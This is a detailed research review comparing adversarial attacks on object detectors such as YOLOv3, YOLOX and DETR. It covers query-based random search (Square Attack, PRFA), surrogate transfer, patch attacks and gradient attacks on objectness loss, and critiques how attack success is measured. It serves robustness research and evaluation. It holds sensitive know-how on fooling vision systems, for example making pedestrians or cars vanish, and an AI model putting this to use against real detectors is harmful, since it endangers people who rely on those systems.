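The small Grounding DINO model looks more robust than YOLO-World at a confidence threshold of 0.1 but far less robust at 0.4, evidently because the attack pushed many of Grounding DINO's confidences between those two values. The threshold can also change which attack looks stronger. If one attack lowers the confidence of many boxes to 0.3 and another removes fewer boxes entirely, the first scores higher at a threshold of 0.5 and the second at 0.1. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes* warns that high success rates at a single high threshold are often fragile, and plots success over the full range of thresholds instead.

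The choice between true labels and clean predictions can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 cars in the clean images and also reports 20 false ones. Attack A removes 20 correct boxes and all 20 false ones, while attack B removes 30 correct boxes and no false ones. A looks stronger when measured against the 100 clean predictions, because it succeeds on 40% of them and B on 30%. But B is stronger when measured against the true labels, because it leaves only 50 cars detected and A leaves 60. This could realistically happen because false boxes often have low confidence and are easy to remove.

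Query averages can mislead if they leave out failures. Suppose two attacks run on 100 images with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. Attack C succeeds on 50 easy images after 200 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack D does the same on those 50 images, but it also succeeds on 40 harder ones after 2,000 queries each. The average over successful attacks is 200 queries for C and 1,000 for D, which makes D look weaker even though it succeeds on more images.

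| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 200 | 2,100 |
| D | 90% | 1,000 | 1,300 |

D is at least as good as C on every image, but averaging over successes alone makes it seem to need five times as many queries. Counting each failure as 4,000 queries corrects the order, although the result then depends on the query limit. A plot of success rate against queries avoids both problems. The same bias can affect other measures. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, for example, averages relative patch area over successfully attacked objects only.

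### The survey by Nguyen and colleagues

In their survey, published in a journal in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attacks can't be compared fairly from published results. Studies use different detectors and different data, from full public test sets to small subsets and private videos. Some studies report mAP while others use their own measures, some attack every class while others attack only selected objects, and query limits vary widely. Even detectors with the same name can differ, because software libraries distribute different trained weights and sometimes update them. Many attacks have no public code, or their code no longer runs alongside other attacks.

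They therefore ran five attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, using the 5,000 COCO validation images. Each attack could make at most 10 queries, with one gradient iteration counted as one query. The L-infinity limit was 10 levels, except for two patch attacks that cannot work within it. They reported the relative fall in mAP and the time per image, but left out success rates because the definitions differed too much.

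The untargeted attack from *TOG* reduced mAP the most, by more than half on both detectors. It took less than 4 seconds per image on Faster R-CNN and less than 1 second on YOLOv3. DPatch, a patch attack, reduced mAP on Faster R-CNN only from 58.1 to 54.4, but its original design uses thousands of iterations.

EBAD was slightly stronger after one query than after ten when it used Faster R-CNN to attack Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues observed that its perturbation shrank from 10 levels to about 5 over the iterations. They suggest that the attack was optimizing for changed labels rather than for lower mAP, the score used to compare all the attacks.

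Both attacks are limited to 10 queries, which puts Square Attack at a disadvantage because random search needs many attempts. Liang and colleagues gave it up to 4,000 queries, whereas with 10 it could try only its stripes and nine squares. Nguyen and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that a detector's operator may notice thousands of similar queries. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Square Attack would do against an operator who doesn't monitor queries.

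In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues computed EBAD perturbations on each of seven detectors and tested them on all seven, using 500 images. A YOLOv3 with a small MobileNet backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features) lost 43% of its mAP when attacked directly, the most of any detector, but only 4% on average to perturbations computed on other detectors, the least of any. They conclude that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to transfer attacks aren't correlated, although seven detectors and one attack are weak evidence for a general rule.

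They also found that DETR's score fell by only 8% when it was attacked directly. This may reflect a weak attack more than a strong detector, since random noise with the same L-infinity limit lowered the score by 5.5% on the full image set in their third experiment.

The third experiment tested transfer on 26 detectors. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 lowered the scores of newer detectors such as RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO by less than 10%. Adding two more source models strengthened the attack, increasing the drop on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 15% to 23%. Scores fell most on small objects. With only two source models, the same detector lost 27% on small objects and 14% on large ones. The figures by object size average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, while the overall figures use only 0.5, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

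### The benchmark by Winter and colleagues

Winter and colleagues tried to make results comparable with a common test for four digital attacks that perturb the whole image. They ran COCO-trained detectors on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

- OSFD distorts the internal features that a network uses to recognise objects, without aiming for a particular error.
- EBAD combines several source models to change an object's label, and adjusts their weights by querying a victim model.
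- CAA also changes labels, and adds or alters other objects that usually appear with the target class.
- Phantom Sponges uses one perturbation for all images to fabricate objects.

The benchmark doesn't include Square Attack or plain PGD. It also contains no vanishing attack, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code. They excluded TOG because it transferred badly even between two implementations of YOLOv3. Its untargeted version reduced mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation it was made for, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other. They also excluded AFOG, an attack on transformers. It lowered DETR's mAP to 13.2 at the image size used in the attack, but mAP recovered to 66.6 when they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

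The table gives the clean mAP and the percentage of it that each attack removed. CAA and EBAD use ε = 30. EBAD queries YOLOv3, and the source model for OSFD is in the heading.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
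| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

CAA and EBAD used both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as source models, so their high figures on these two detectors aren't transfer results. OSFD was the strongest attack on detectors that weren't used as its source models. It took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

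The table supports a narrower claim than Winter and colleagues' conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformers, because only DINO resisted every attack. DETR, a transformer-based detector, lost about 90% of its mAP to OSFD, and the Mask R-CNN in this test, which has a transformer backbone, lost 85.5% to perturbations made on YOLOv3. DINO had the highest clean score and a large backbone, so its architecture may not fully explain its resistance. YOLOX, which is convolutional, also lost little to CAA and EBAD.

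The strongest attack on DINO was OSFD with Mask R-CNN as the source model, which also has a Swin backbone. It removed 40.2%, more than the 27.3% that Winter and colleagues emphasise. An attack made on a source model more similar to DINO might do more damage.

The separate scores mostly matched the attackers' goals. On YOLOv3, EBAD, a mislabeling attack, lowered CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by only 19.5%. OSFD lowered AP_loc by 93.5% and CSR by 70.2%. The published scores for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error, so at least one of the two rows is unreliable.

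Phantom Sponges, which is designed to add false boxes, lowered AP_loc on YOLOv3 by only 10.1%. Its universal perturbation may be weak, but AP also ignores false boxes that rank below all the correct ones. A count of false boxes would measure this attack better.

Winter and colleagues kept most of the attacks' original settings, so the attacks did not have equal budgets. OSFD had the smallest L-infinity value, 7 levels, but an LPIPS of 0.20 when made on YOLOv3. Winter and colleagues use this as evidence that L-infinity is a poor guide to visibility. The comparison isn't quite sound, because they measured L-infinity at the attack's internal image size and LPIPS after resizing to the original dimensions. PASCAL VOC images are at most about 500 pixels on each side, so changing every value by 7 levels would give an L2 length of at most about 6,060. The reported L2 length is about 8,256, so resizing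 must have added further changes. The comparison between CAA and EBAD supports their conclusion better.

An attack's measured strength still depends heavily on the set-up. Two teams ran EBAD on YOLOv3 with an L-infinity limit of 10. With Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as source models, Nguyen and colleagues measured a fall in mAP of about 20%, from 52.8 to 42.4. Winter and colleagues measured a fall of 71%, from 75.8 to 22.0. The studies used different test images and numbers of iterations, and neither isolates the effect of each.

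### Adversarial training in the benchmark

Winter and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images. They continued training YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on perturbed images from the VOC 2007 training and validation set, then ran the same attacks on the test set. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv3.

| Additional training images | Clean test images | OSFD | EBAD, ε = 50 |
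|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on only OSFD or only EBAD left the detector weaker against the other attack. Training on a mixture of the two nearly matched the better of them against each attack, and lowered clean mAP by 2.8 points. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. Replacing some of the attacked training images with clean ones recovered little clean accuracy and often greatly reduced robustness. YOLOv3 scored 23.0 against OSFD when only 25% of the training images contained CAA perturbations, compared with 53.0 when all of them did.

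Part of the improvement came from further training on VOC images rather than from the attacks. Further training on clean images alone raised YOLOv3's score against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. A fair comparison therefore sets an adversarially trained detector against the one trained further on clean images.

Winter and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the test attacks against each retrained detector. One result suggests they may not have. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scored 73.6 against EBAD at ε = 10, slightly more than its 73.5 on clean images. An attack tailored to the new weights should have lowered the score. If the perturbations were computed against the original detector, the scores in the table measure resistance to those earlier attacks, and an attacker with access to the retrained weights could probably do more damage.

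## How much damage do query attacks do to YOLO networks?

Square Attack can cut YOLOv3's mAP by a little under half when allowed to change each colour value by up to about 13 levels and send up to 4,000 queries. With a smaller budget, it makes YOLOv11n miss a lone object in about a quarter of images. The evidence comes from a few small studies that differ in their losses, budgets and definitions of success.

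### The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack

Liang and colleagues presented the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (PRFA) at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021. They knew of no earlier query attack on object detectors. PRFA keeps Square Attack's random search but changes the loss and the squares.

PRFA tries to lower a loss summed over all pairs of predicted and true boxes that share a class. A pair adds its IoU if the predicted box has a confidence of at least 0.90. Otherwise, it adds the margin between the score of the box's class and the highest score of any other class, multiplied by a fixed weight λ. Computing this margin requires the second-highest score, although Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only the highest.

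The switch at 0.90 can make the attack discard a useful change. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.91, the next class scores 0.05, and λ is 1. The pair contributes 0.80. If a new square lowers the confidence to 0.89 without moving the box, the contribution rises to 0.84, so the attack rejects the square. A smaller λ would avoid this.

PRFA places its squares near objects. Liang and colleagues had noticed that gradient attacks on SSD and Faster R-CNN concentrate their perturbations on the outlines of objects and a few critical points. An attacker could locate these areas with a second network that outlines objects or marks key points on them, but the reported experiments used only the attacked detector's output.

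PRFA also reverses the sign of the perturbation in half of each square, splitting it into two rectangles of opposite sign. This is meant to stop a neighbouring candidate from replacing a box that the attack has suppressed. Liang and colleagues found that the detector was more likely to split an object into several boxes when the noise differed between parts of the object than when it was uniform. The apparent conflict with the finding in *Square Attack* that a single sign per square works best against convolutional filters is limited, because the flip affects few filter windows. In a 20 × 20 square, only 36 of the 324 windows of 3 × 3 pixels cross the line where the sign changes.

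Finally, PRFA starts by changing four squares in each query, then drops to two at query 20 and one at query 100. Liang and colleagues derive a convergence rate that improves with the number of squares, so changing four at a time should need about a quarter of the queries that changing one does. The derivation assumes that the detector's output changes smoothly, which isn't true of its final boxes. PRFA also changes only one square per query for more than 97% of a 4,000-query run.

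Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Faster R-CNN.

| Version | mAP | AP50 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares anywhere in the image | 28 | 50 | 3,787 |
| Squares near objects | 26 | 48 | 3,667 |
| Near objects, with sign flip | 24 | 42 | 3,342 |
| Near objects, with parallel squares | 22 | 40 | 3,513 |
| Full PRFA | 21 | 41 | 3,331 |

Parallel squares lowered mAP more than the sign flip did, even though they are active for only 100 queries. The sign flip saved more queries. Adding it to parallel squares lowered mAP by one point but raised AP50 by one point. With only 100 images, differences this small could be due to chance.

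### Results on YOLOv3

The YOLOv3 test used the same loss and set-up as the tests on Faster R-CNN, ATSS and FCOS. It covered 100 COCO images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale) and up to about 4,000 queries per image. The last two score columns give the mAP on small objects (area under 32 × 32 pixels) and large objects (area over 96 × 96 pixels).

| Attack on YOLOv3 | mAP | AP50 | AP75 | Small | Large | Average queries |
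|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 70 | 47 | 16 | 65 | |
| NES | 41 | 68 | 43 | 16 | 59 | 3,958 |
| ZO-SignSGD | 39 | 64 | 40 | 19 | 59 | 3,958 |
| SignHunter | 39 | 66 | 40 | 19 | 58 | 3,911 |
| Square Attack | 25 | 49 | 22 | 15 | 34 | 3,192 |
| PRFA | 24 | 46 | 22 | 13 | 36 | 2,949 |

Square Attack does clearly more damage to YOLOv3 than the older methods. It reduces mAP by 44%, while NES reduces it by 9%. But the detector still works fairly well when measured by AP50, a looser metric, which falls by only 30%.

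Most of the damage is to large objects, whose score nearly halves, while the score on small objects barely changes. YOLOv3 was already poor at finding small objects in the clean images, so that score had less room to fall. The small-object figures are also noisy. Two of the attacks appear to raise the score from 16 to 19, probably because the sample is small.

Against YOLOv3, PRFA lowers mAP by one point more than Square Attack and uses 243 fewer queries (about 8%). Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the sign flip and the other changes help at all on this network.

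The query averages also give a rough idea of how often the attacks succeeded, meaning they left no final box with the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5. If each failure counts as 4,000 queries, Square Attack's average of 3,192 means that it succeeded on at least 21 of the 100 images. The same calculation gives a minimum of 27 for PRFA. If Square Attack's successful runs took 2,000 queries on average, it succeeded on about 40 images.

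### YOLOv3 as a transfer target

Liang and colleagues then ran each detector on the images that PRFA had perturbed for the other detectors. The table gives the resulting mAP.

| PRFA run against | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | YOLOv3 | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 51 | 54 | 45 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21 | 30 | 22 | 27 |
| ATSS | 26 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| YOLOv3 | 32 | 36 | 24 | 35 |
| FCOS | 28 | 35 | 16 | 23 |

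They conclude that YOLOv3 was the easiest detector to attack this way, but the evidence comes mostly from one source detector, FCOS. Perturbations made on FCOS removed 64% of YOLOv3's mAP, compared with 45% of Faster R-CNN's and 35% of ATSS's. Those made on Faster R-CNN removed 51% of YOLOv3's mAP and 50% of FCOS's, and those made on ATSS removed slightly less from YOLOv3 than from Faster R-CNN or FCOS. YOLOv3 had the lowest scores under attack, but it also had the lowest score on clean images.

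The result from FCOS is more informative about the strength of the search. PRFA lowered YOLOv3's mAP to 24 with up to 4,000 queries, and Square Attack lowered it to 25. The images from FCOS, made without querying YOLOv3, lowered it to 16 under the same perturbation budget, so more harmful perturbations existed that neither search found. A detector's score under either attack shows how far the search got, and the worst-case score within the budget can be much lower.

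Gradient attacks did more damage than PRFA to Faster R-CNN but transferred less well to YOLOv3. Liang and colleagues ran three of them on Faster R-CNN, all designed to transfer to other networks. They lowered its mAP to between 1 and 5, compared with 21 for PRFA. On YOLOv3, the same images left mAP at 40 to 43, while PRFA's images from Faster R-CNN lowered it to 22. The gradient perturbations may have been fitted too closely to Faster R-CNN, whereas coarse rectangles disturb many convolutional networks in a similar way. But the comparison didn't include random stripes or rectangles of the same strength, so part of the transfer could come from any coarse pattern of 13 levels.

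### Genetic search with surrogate models

*A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaced random search with a genetic algorithm. Its attack, GARSDC, keeps two candidate perturbations, copies parts of the better one into the other and adds random changes. It works on one randomly chosen patch at a time and divides that patch into four parts.

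The attack gives equal weight to making correct boxes lose their label and preserving false boxes. The false boxes are meant to prevent a new correct box from replacing one that the attack has removed. The attack uses margins between class scores for both aims, and uses IoU only to determine which boxes the current patch affects.

GARSDC also starts from a much better position than Square Attack. Before its first query, the attacker runs 20 gradient steps on each of two surrogate detectors, Faster R-CNN and SSD, and uses the results as the two initial candidates. GARSDC therefore combines a transfer attack with a query attack, and its query count excludes the gradient steps on the surrogates.

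The study tested YOLOX, a later YOLO version, with the same budget and query limit as the PRFA study.

| Attack on YOLOX | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | |
| SignHunter | 37 | 3,651 |
| Square Attack | 32 | 3,502 |
| PRFA | 31 | 3,220 |
| PRFA, starting from one surrogate | 31 | 3,175 |
| PRFA with GARSDC's loss | 28 | 3,109 |
| GARSDC, starting from one surrogate | 31 | 3,170 |
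| GARSDC, starting from two surrogates | 23 | 2,691 |

Square Attack removed 38% of YOLOX's mAP, about the same share as on YOLOv3. PRFA was again only one point stronger, while the full GARSDC attack removed 56%.

Most of that gain seems to come from the second surrogate, SSD. With only the first, GARSDC did no better than PRFA. The first surrogate had a ResNet backbone, and the study found that perturbations transfer best between detectors with similar backbones. On GFL, which uses a modified ResNet, starting from that surrogate strengthened PRFA considerably, lowering mAP from 31 to 21. YOLOX has its own backbone, and starting from a surrogate made no difference there until the attack added SSD, whose backbone differs from both ResNet and YOLOX's.

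According to the abstract, GARSDC reduces queries "by about 1000 times", which appears to be a slip for about 1,000 fewer queries. Across the six detectors in the main comparison, the average fell from about 3,550 queries to 2,540, a drop of 29%. The drop on YOLOX was 16%.

### Images with a single detection

Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested query attacks on YOLOv11n, the smallest YOLOv11 model. They used COCO test images in which the model detected exactly one object. They ran each attack for up to 3,500 iterations, separately for each of three goals: removing the detection, changing its label and adding a false detection.

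They limited Square Attack and PRFA to perturbations with an L2 length of 4/255 after normalising for image size, or a root-mean-square change of 4 levels per colour value. In the YOLOv3 experiment, Square Attack could change every value by about 13 levels, so its perturbations could be about three times as strong.

The table also includes Sparse-RS, a random search that can change only 0.5% of the image, but by any amount. The rows for several detections come from a second, smaller experiment.

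| Attack | Detections per image | Removed | Relabelled | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | one | 27.7% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| Square Attack | several | 4.4% | 0.6% | 17.3% |
| PRFA | one | 17.7% | 0.2% | 55.6% |
| PRFA | several | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Sparse-RS | one | 76.9% | 5.6% | 88.2% |
| Sparse-RS | several | 13.0% | 2.0% | 17.6% |

Adding a detection is much easier than removing one, because the attack needs to push only one of thousands of candidate boxes, anywhere in the image, above the confidence threshold. To remove a detection, it has to suppress every candidate on the object that could replace the original box. Some of the added boxes may mark real objects that the detector had missed, since the images were selected by the number of detections, not the number of real objects.

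Random noise removed the detection in 0.29% of cases and added one in 0.59%, so image degradation alone does not explain the attack results. The noise was limited to 0.05 on LPIPS, the measure of visible difference. The perturbations Square Attack used to add detections averaged 0.029.

PRFA did worse than Square Attack for all three goals, whereas it had done slightly better on YOLOv3 and YOLOX. The budget was different, and PRFA's changes were designed for images with many objects, but it also did worse on images with several detections. There is therefore no consistent evidence that PRFA improves on the simpler Square Attack against YOLO networks.

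The low relabelling rate is probably due more to the attacks than to the detector. A version of Navaratnarajah and colleagues' BlackCAtt attack changed the label in 21.8% of cases, even though it uses only the detector's boxes and labels. It was limited to an LPIPS of 0.05, so its result is only loosely comparable with Square Attack's 5.4%, but it shows that small visible changes can cause relabelling far more often.

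Square Attack needed an average of 274 queries to remove an object, far fewer than the 3,192 on YOLOv3. The 274 must exclude failed runs, because 72% of runs failed and counting each failure as 3,500 queries would raise the average to about 2,600. The attack hides some objects quickly but fails to hide most of the others. Successful attacks generally needed a larger L2 change when the original detection was more confident, so the quick successes may include many low-confidence detections.

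Square Attack removed only 8.1% of detections from RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but added a false detection in 93.9% of cases. It removed a larger share of detections from YOLOv11n and added false ones slightly less often.

### Images with several detections

Square Attack's removal rate is 27.7% on images with one detection and 4.4% on images with several. The main text of the study describes the two sets of results as similar, but the supplement says that the removal rate "drops to 5%" with several detections and that the task becomes highly challenging. The table supports the supplement, as only the ranking of the attacks stays roughly the same.

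It is less clear what the 4.4% is a percentage of. It can't be the 200 images in the experiment, because 4.4% of 200 is 8.8. Perhaps it is a percentage of detections. That could explain why the rate for adding a detection also fell so sharply, from 79.2% to 17.3%, even though a few extra objects shouldn't make it much harder to create a false one. Part of the drop in both rates may come from how they were counted.

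Some of the drop is probably real, because a square that hides one object can make another detectable again. But the size of that effect is uncertain, and 4.4% doesn't measure the chance that Square Attack hides a given pedestrian in a busy street.

### What guidance costs

BlackCAtt perturbs only the small set of pixels that is enough on its own to produce the detection. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also used these pixel sets to guide Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS.

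Square Attack normally changes about 99% of the image, but the guided version changed about 7% when removing detections. The guided version succeeded slightly less often, in 24.0% of cases instead of 27.7%.

The guided attacks also appear to need fewer queries when the search for the pixel set is not counted. To add a detection, guided Square Attack averaged 23 queries and the ordinary version 107. The search takes about 2,125 more calls to the detector, which raises the guided total to about 2,150, or 20 times as many as the ordinary attack.

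The attacker can reuse the pixel set for all three goals, but the attack still takes more queries in total than ordinary Square Attack. BlackCAtt's own loss-based version averaged 261 queries to remove the detection, 702 to relabel it and 42 to add one. The initial search brings the total to about 3,130. Ordinary Square Attack needed about 1,220 for the same three goals, again counting only successful runs. Guidance suits an attacker who cares more about changing as little of the image as possible than about the number of queries.

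### Fewer queries with a different budget

A patch attack can change pixels by any amount, but its budget limits the area it can change. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* introduces PatchBandit, which searches for a patch's position, content and size at the same time. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it when progress stalls.

On YOLOv5, PatchBandit suppressed the top class in 77.5% of images, with a median patch area of 8.3%. An attack counted as successful only if the confidence of that class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. The study gives a median of 49 queries in its text and in one table, but 1,079 in another table. The larger number is probably correct, because 49 seems to be the number of iterations, each of which uses 22 queries. This fits the second table, where 1,079 equals 49 × 22 + 1 and the 8 queries listed for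 Faster R-CNN become 177 by the same formula.

PatchBandit needed 1,079 queries, which is still fewer than Square Attack needed on YOLOv3, but the gap is much smaller than readers would expect from the headline number. A variant with a fixed, larger patch covering 14.8% of the image needed only 133 queries and succeeded 71.1% of the time.

The patch also allows a much stronger change. The reported areas match an image of 416 × 416 pixels, where a patch covering 8.3% measures 120 × 120. Changing the patch's colour values by 100 levels on average gives a perturbation with an L2 length of at least about 82, compared with at most 36 for a perturbation of 0.05 across the whole image. The patch is also plainly visible and can cover part of the object. PatchBandit's success rate therefore isn't evidence that Square Attack searches inefficiently.

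The Sparse-RS results support the same point with a single detector. Sparse-RS removed 76.9% of YOLOv11n's lone detections and Square Attack removed 27.7%, although both use random search. The Sparse-RS perturbations were far easier to see, with an average LPIPS of 0.24 and about 2.6 times the L2 norm allowed to Square Attack.

An attacker with surrogate models can use even fewer queries. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023), which introduced EBAD, uses only about 20 queries to the victim to adjust how much weight each surrogate's loss gets. Balancing the weights matters because YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's in targeted attacks, so an unweighted sum would mostly attack YOLOv3. EBAD's queries only fine-tune a perturbation already produced with gradients, so 20 of them can't be compared with 20 Square Attack queries, which test random squares.

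### Newer YOLO versions

There appear to be no published Square Attack results for YOLOv10 or YOLO26, the versions that can run without NMS. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) attacks YOLOv10 with patches instead, alternating between training a patch against the detector and training the detector to resist it. Patches from later rounds also worked better against other detectors, and adversarial training alone did not make YOLOv10 resistant enough. These results show that YOLOv10 is vulnerable to patches, but they do not measure how many queries an attacker without access to gradients would need.

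The older results may not apply to the NMS-free versions. A one-to-one head should leave fewer duplicates to replace a suppressed box, so detections could be easier to remove on YOLO26 than on YOLOv11n. But YOLO26 can also run its one-to-many head with NMS, and in that mode duplicates can still replace a suppressed box.

### Which loss did the damage?

None of these experiments used GIoU. PRFA's loss comes closest because it includes IoU, but only for boxes with a confidence of at least 0.90. Only about a quarter of the 5,437 YOLOv11n detections that Navaratnarajah and colleagues analysed had a confidence of 0.91 or more, compared with 84% for RT-DETR. If YOLOv3's scores resemble YOLOv11n's, PRFA's loss would have depended mostly on YOLOv3's class scores and only slightly on its box positions.

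The YOLOv3 scores suggest that boxes moved. Under Square Attack, AP50 fell by 30% and AP75 by 53%, so many boxes must still have been close enough for the looser threshold but not for the stricter one. The gap was wider for the images made on FCOS, which halved YOLOv3's AP50 and cut its AP75 from 47 to 8. But a perturbation can make boxes less accurate whatever loss produced it, and these figures can't separate the effect of the IoU term from that of the score term.

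The other studies use objectives that are less like a box loss. PatchBandit rewards only a drop in confidence, and none of the three goals in the YOLOv11n study is to move a box.

The closest thing to a comparison of losses is the YOLOX experiment that ran PRFA with GARSDC's loss. Replacing the mixture of IoU and scores with class margins alone lowered mAP from 31 to 28 and used about 110 fewer queries. On GFL, the same change lowered mAP from 31 to 27. This is weak evidence against relying on box overlap, because the new loss also rewarded false boxes, which may explain the improvement.

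## How much damage do gradient attacks do to YOLO networks, and which loss works best?

Gradient attacks can bring the mAP of a YOLO network close to zero while changing each colour value by at most 8 levels. The attacks that do this either target the confidence scores or combine several losses. An attack on the box loss alone did much less damage to YOLOv4.

### Three losses on YOLOv4

Choi and Tian attacked YOLOv4 separately through its box loss (CIoU), class loss and objectness loss. They trained one network on KITTI, a set of street images taken from a car, to detect cars, cyclists and pedestrians. KITTI's test images have no public labels, so they trained on half of the 7,481 labelled images and tested on the other half. They trained another network on COCO_traffic, a selection of COCO images with eight classes such as buses and stop signs, and tested it on 3,028 images. On clean images,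 the KITTI network had an mAP of 80.1 and the COCO_traffic network had an mAP of 66.1, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The attacks were single-step FGSM and PGD with ten steps of one level each. The table shows how many points of mAP each attack removed.

| Data and attack | Budget (levels) | Box | Class | Objectness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
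| KITTI, FGSM | 8 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 27.3 | 22.0 |
| KITTI, PGD | 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 42.6 | 42.4 |
| KITTI, PGD | 8 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| COCO_traffic, FGSM | 8 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| COCO_traffic, PGD | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| COCO_traffic, PGD | 8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47.1 | 46.9 |

At a budget of 8, PGD on the objectness loss did about five times as much damage as PGD on the box loss on KITTI, and more than 14 times as much on COCO_traffic. Even with a budget of 2, the objectness attack removed four times as much mAP on KITTI as the box attack did with a budget of 8. The abstract describes the objectness attack as 45.17% more effective than the others, but this figure is a difference in mAP points.

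Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the damage from the objectness attack on KITTI but made almost no difference to the box attack. This is surprising, because ten steps should raise the box loss much more than one step. The boxes may have moved without their IoU falling below 0.5, which would leave the score unchanged.

Alternatively, much of the damage may have come from general image degradation. The box and class attacks removed nearly the same amount of mAP at each budget, as would be expected if the choice of loss hardly mattered. At a budget of 8, the box attack lowered the COCO_traffic score by 4.9% of its clean value, about as much as random noise lowered DETR's score in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. The detectors and data differ, so settling the question would require testing random noise on YOLOv4 itself.

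### Why objectness does more damage

YOLOv4's objectness loss covers every candidate box. If a candidate has an objectness score C, its contribution is

−log(C) if it should contain an object, and −λ log(1 − C) if it should not

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. An attack that raises this loss lowers the scores of boxes on real objects and raises the scores of boxes on background. The box and class losses cover only the few candidates that training has assigned to an object, so they can't reward the attack for creating false boxes elsewhere. In the example images that Choi and Tian show, the objectness attack produced many false boxes and the other two produced far fewer.

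Objectness also affects whether a real object stays in the output, because it is a factor in the box's confidence. If an attack lowers a car's objectness from 0.95 to 0.20, a confidence threshold of 0.25 removes the box, even though its position and label are still correct.

In a related explanation, Choi and Tian argue that localisation and classification both depend heavily on objectness. They also cite the overlapping groups in their plot of attacked images, but the structure of the loss seems to support the explanation better than that single plot does.

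Adding the box and class losses to the objectness loss made the attack slightly weaker in all 16 combinations of data, method and budget. With PGD the gap was at most one point, probably because the objectness gradient dominates the sum. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the objectness loss by 3 and lowers the box loss by 0.4. The sum still rises by 2.6, so PGD brightens the pixel, as it would for objectness alone. A larger weight on the box loss could change the step, but these results give little reason to expect a larger drop in AP50 from it.

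The box attack was more useful for training. Choi and Tian trained each YOLOv4 network on clean images and FGSM images made from a single loss with a budget of 4. They then attacked these networks using PGD on the objectness loss, with the same budget.

| Images used in training | KITTI mAP under attack | COCO_traffic mAP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Clean and box attack | 37.9 | 33.2 |
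| Clean and class attack | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Clean and objectness attack | 49.4 | 33.3 |

On COCO_traffic, training on box attacks protected the network against the objectness attack just as well as training on objectness attacks did. The losses may therefore exploit some of the same weaknesses. But training on randomly perturbed images might also have helped, and the comparison doesn't include a network trained that way.

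### Objectness attacks on YOLOv3

The attacks in *TOG* did even more damage to YOLOv3. Chow and colleagues used a budget of about 8 levels and ran ten iterations with steps of about 2 levels, so a colour value could travel up to 20 levels in total during the attack, compared with 10 in the YOLOv4 experiment.

Their vanishing attack lowers the detector's ordinary training loss after replacing the list of true objects with an empty one. The box and class terms drop out because they apply only to candidates assigned to an object. The remaining term penalises high objectness on background, and it now covers every candidate in the image. The attack therefore works through objectness alone, although it formally uses the full training loss.

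| Detector and data | Clean mAP | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| YOLOv3 with MobileNet, VOC | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.9 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 0.9 |

The mislabeling column shows the stronger of two versions, which gives each object the label with the lowest predicted probability. This attack lowers the full training loss with the new labels, so it doesn't test the class loss alone. None of the three attacks uses only the box loss.

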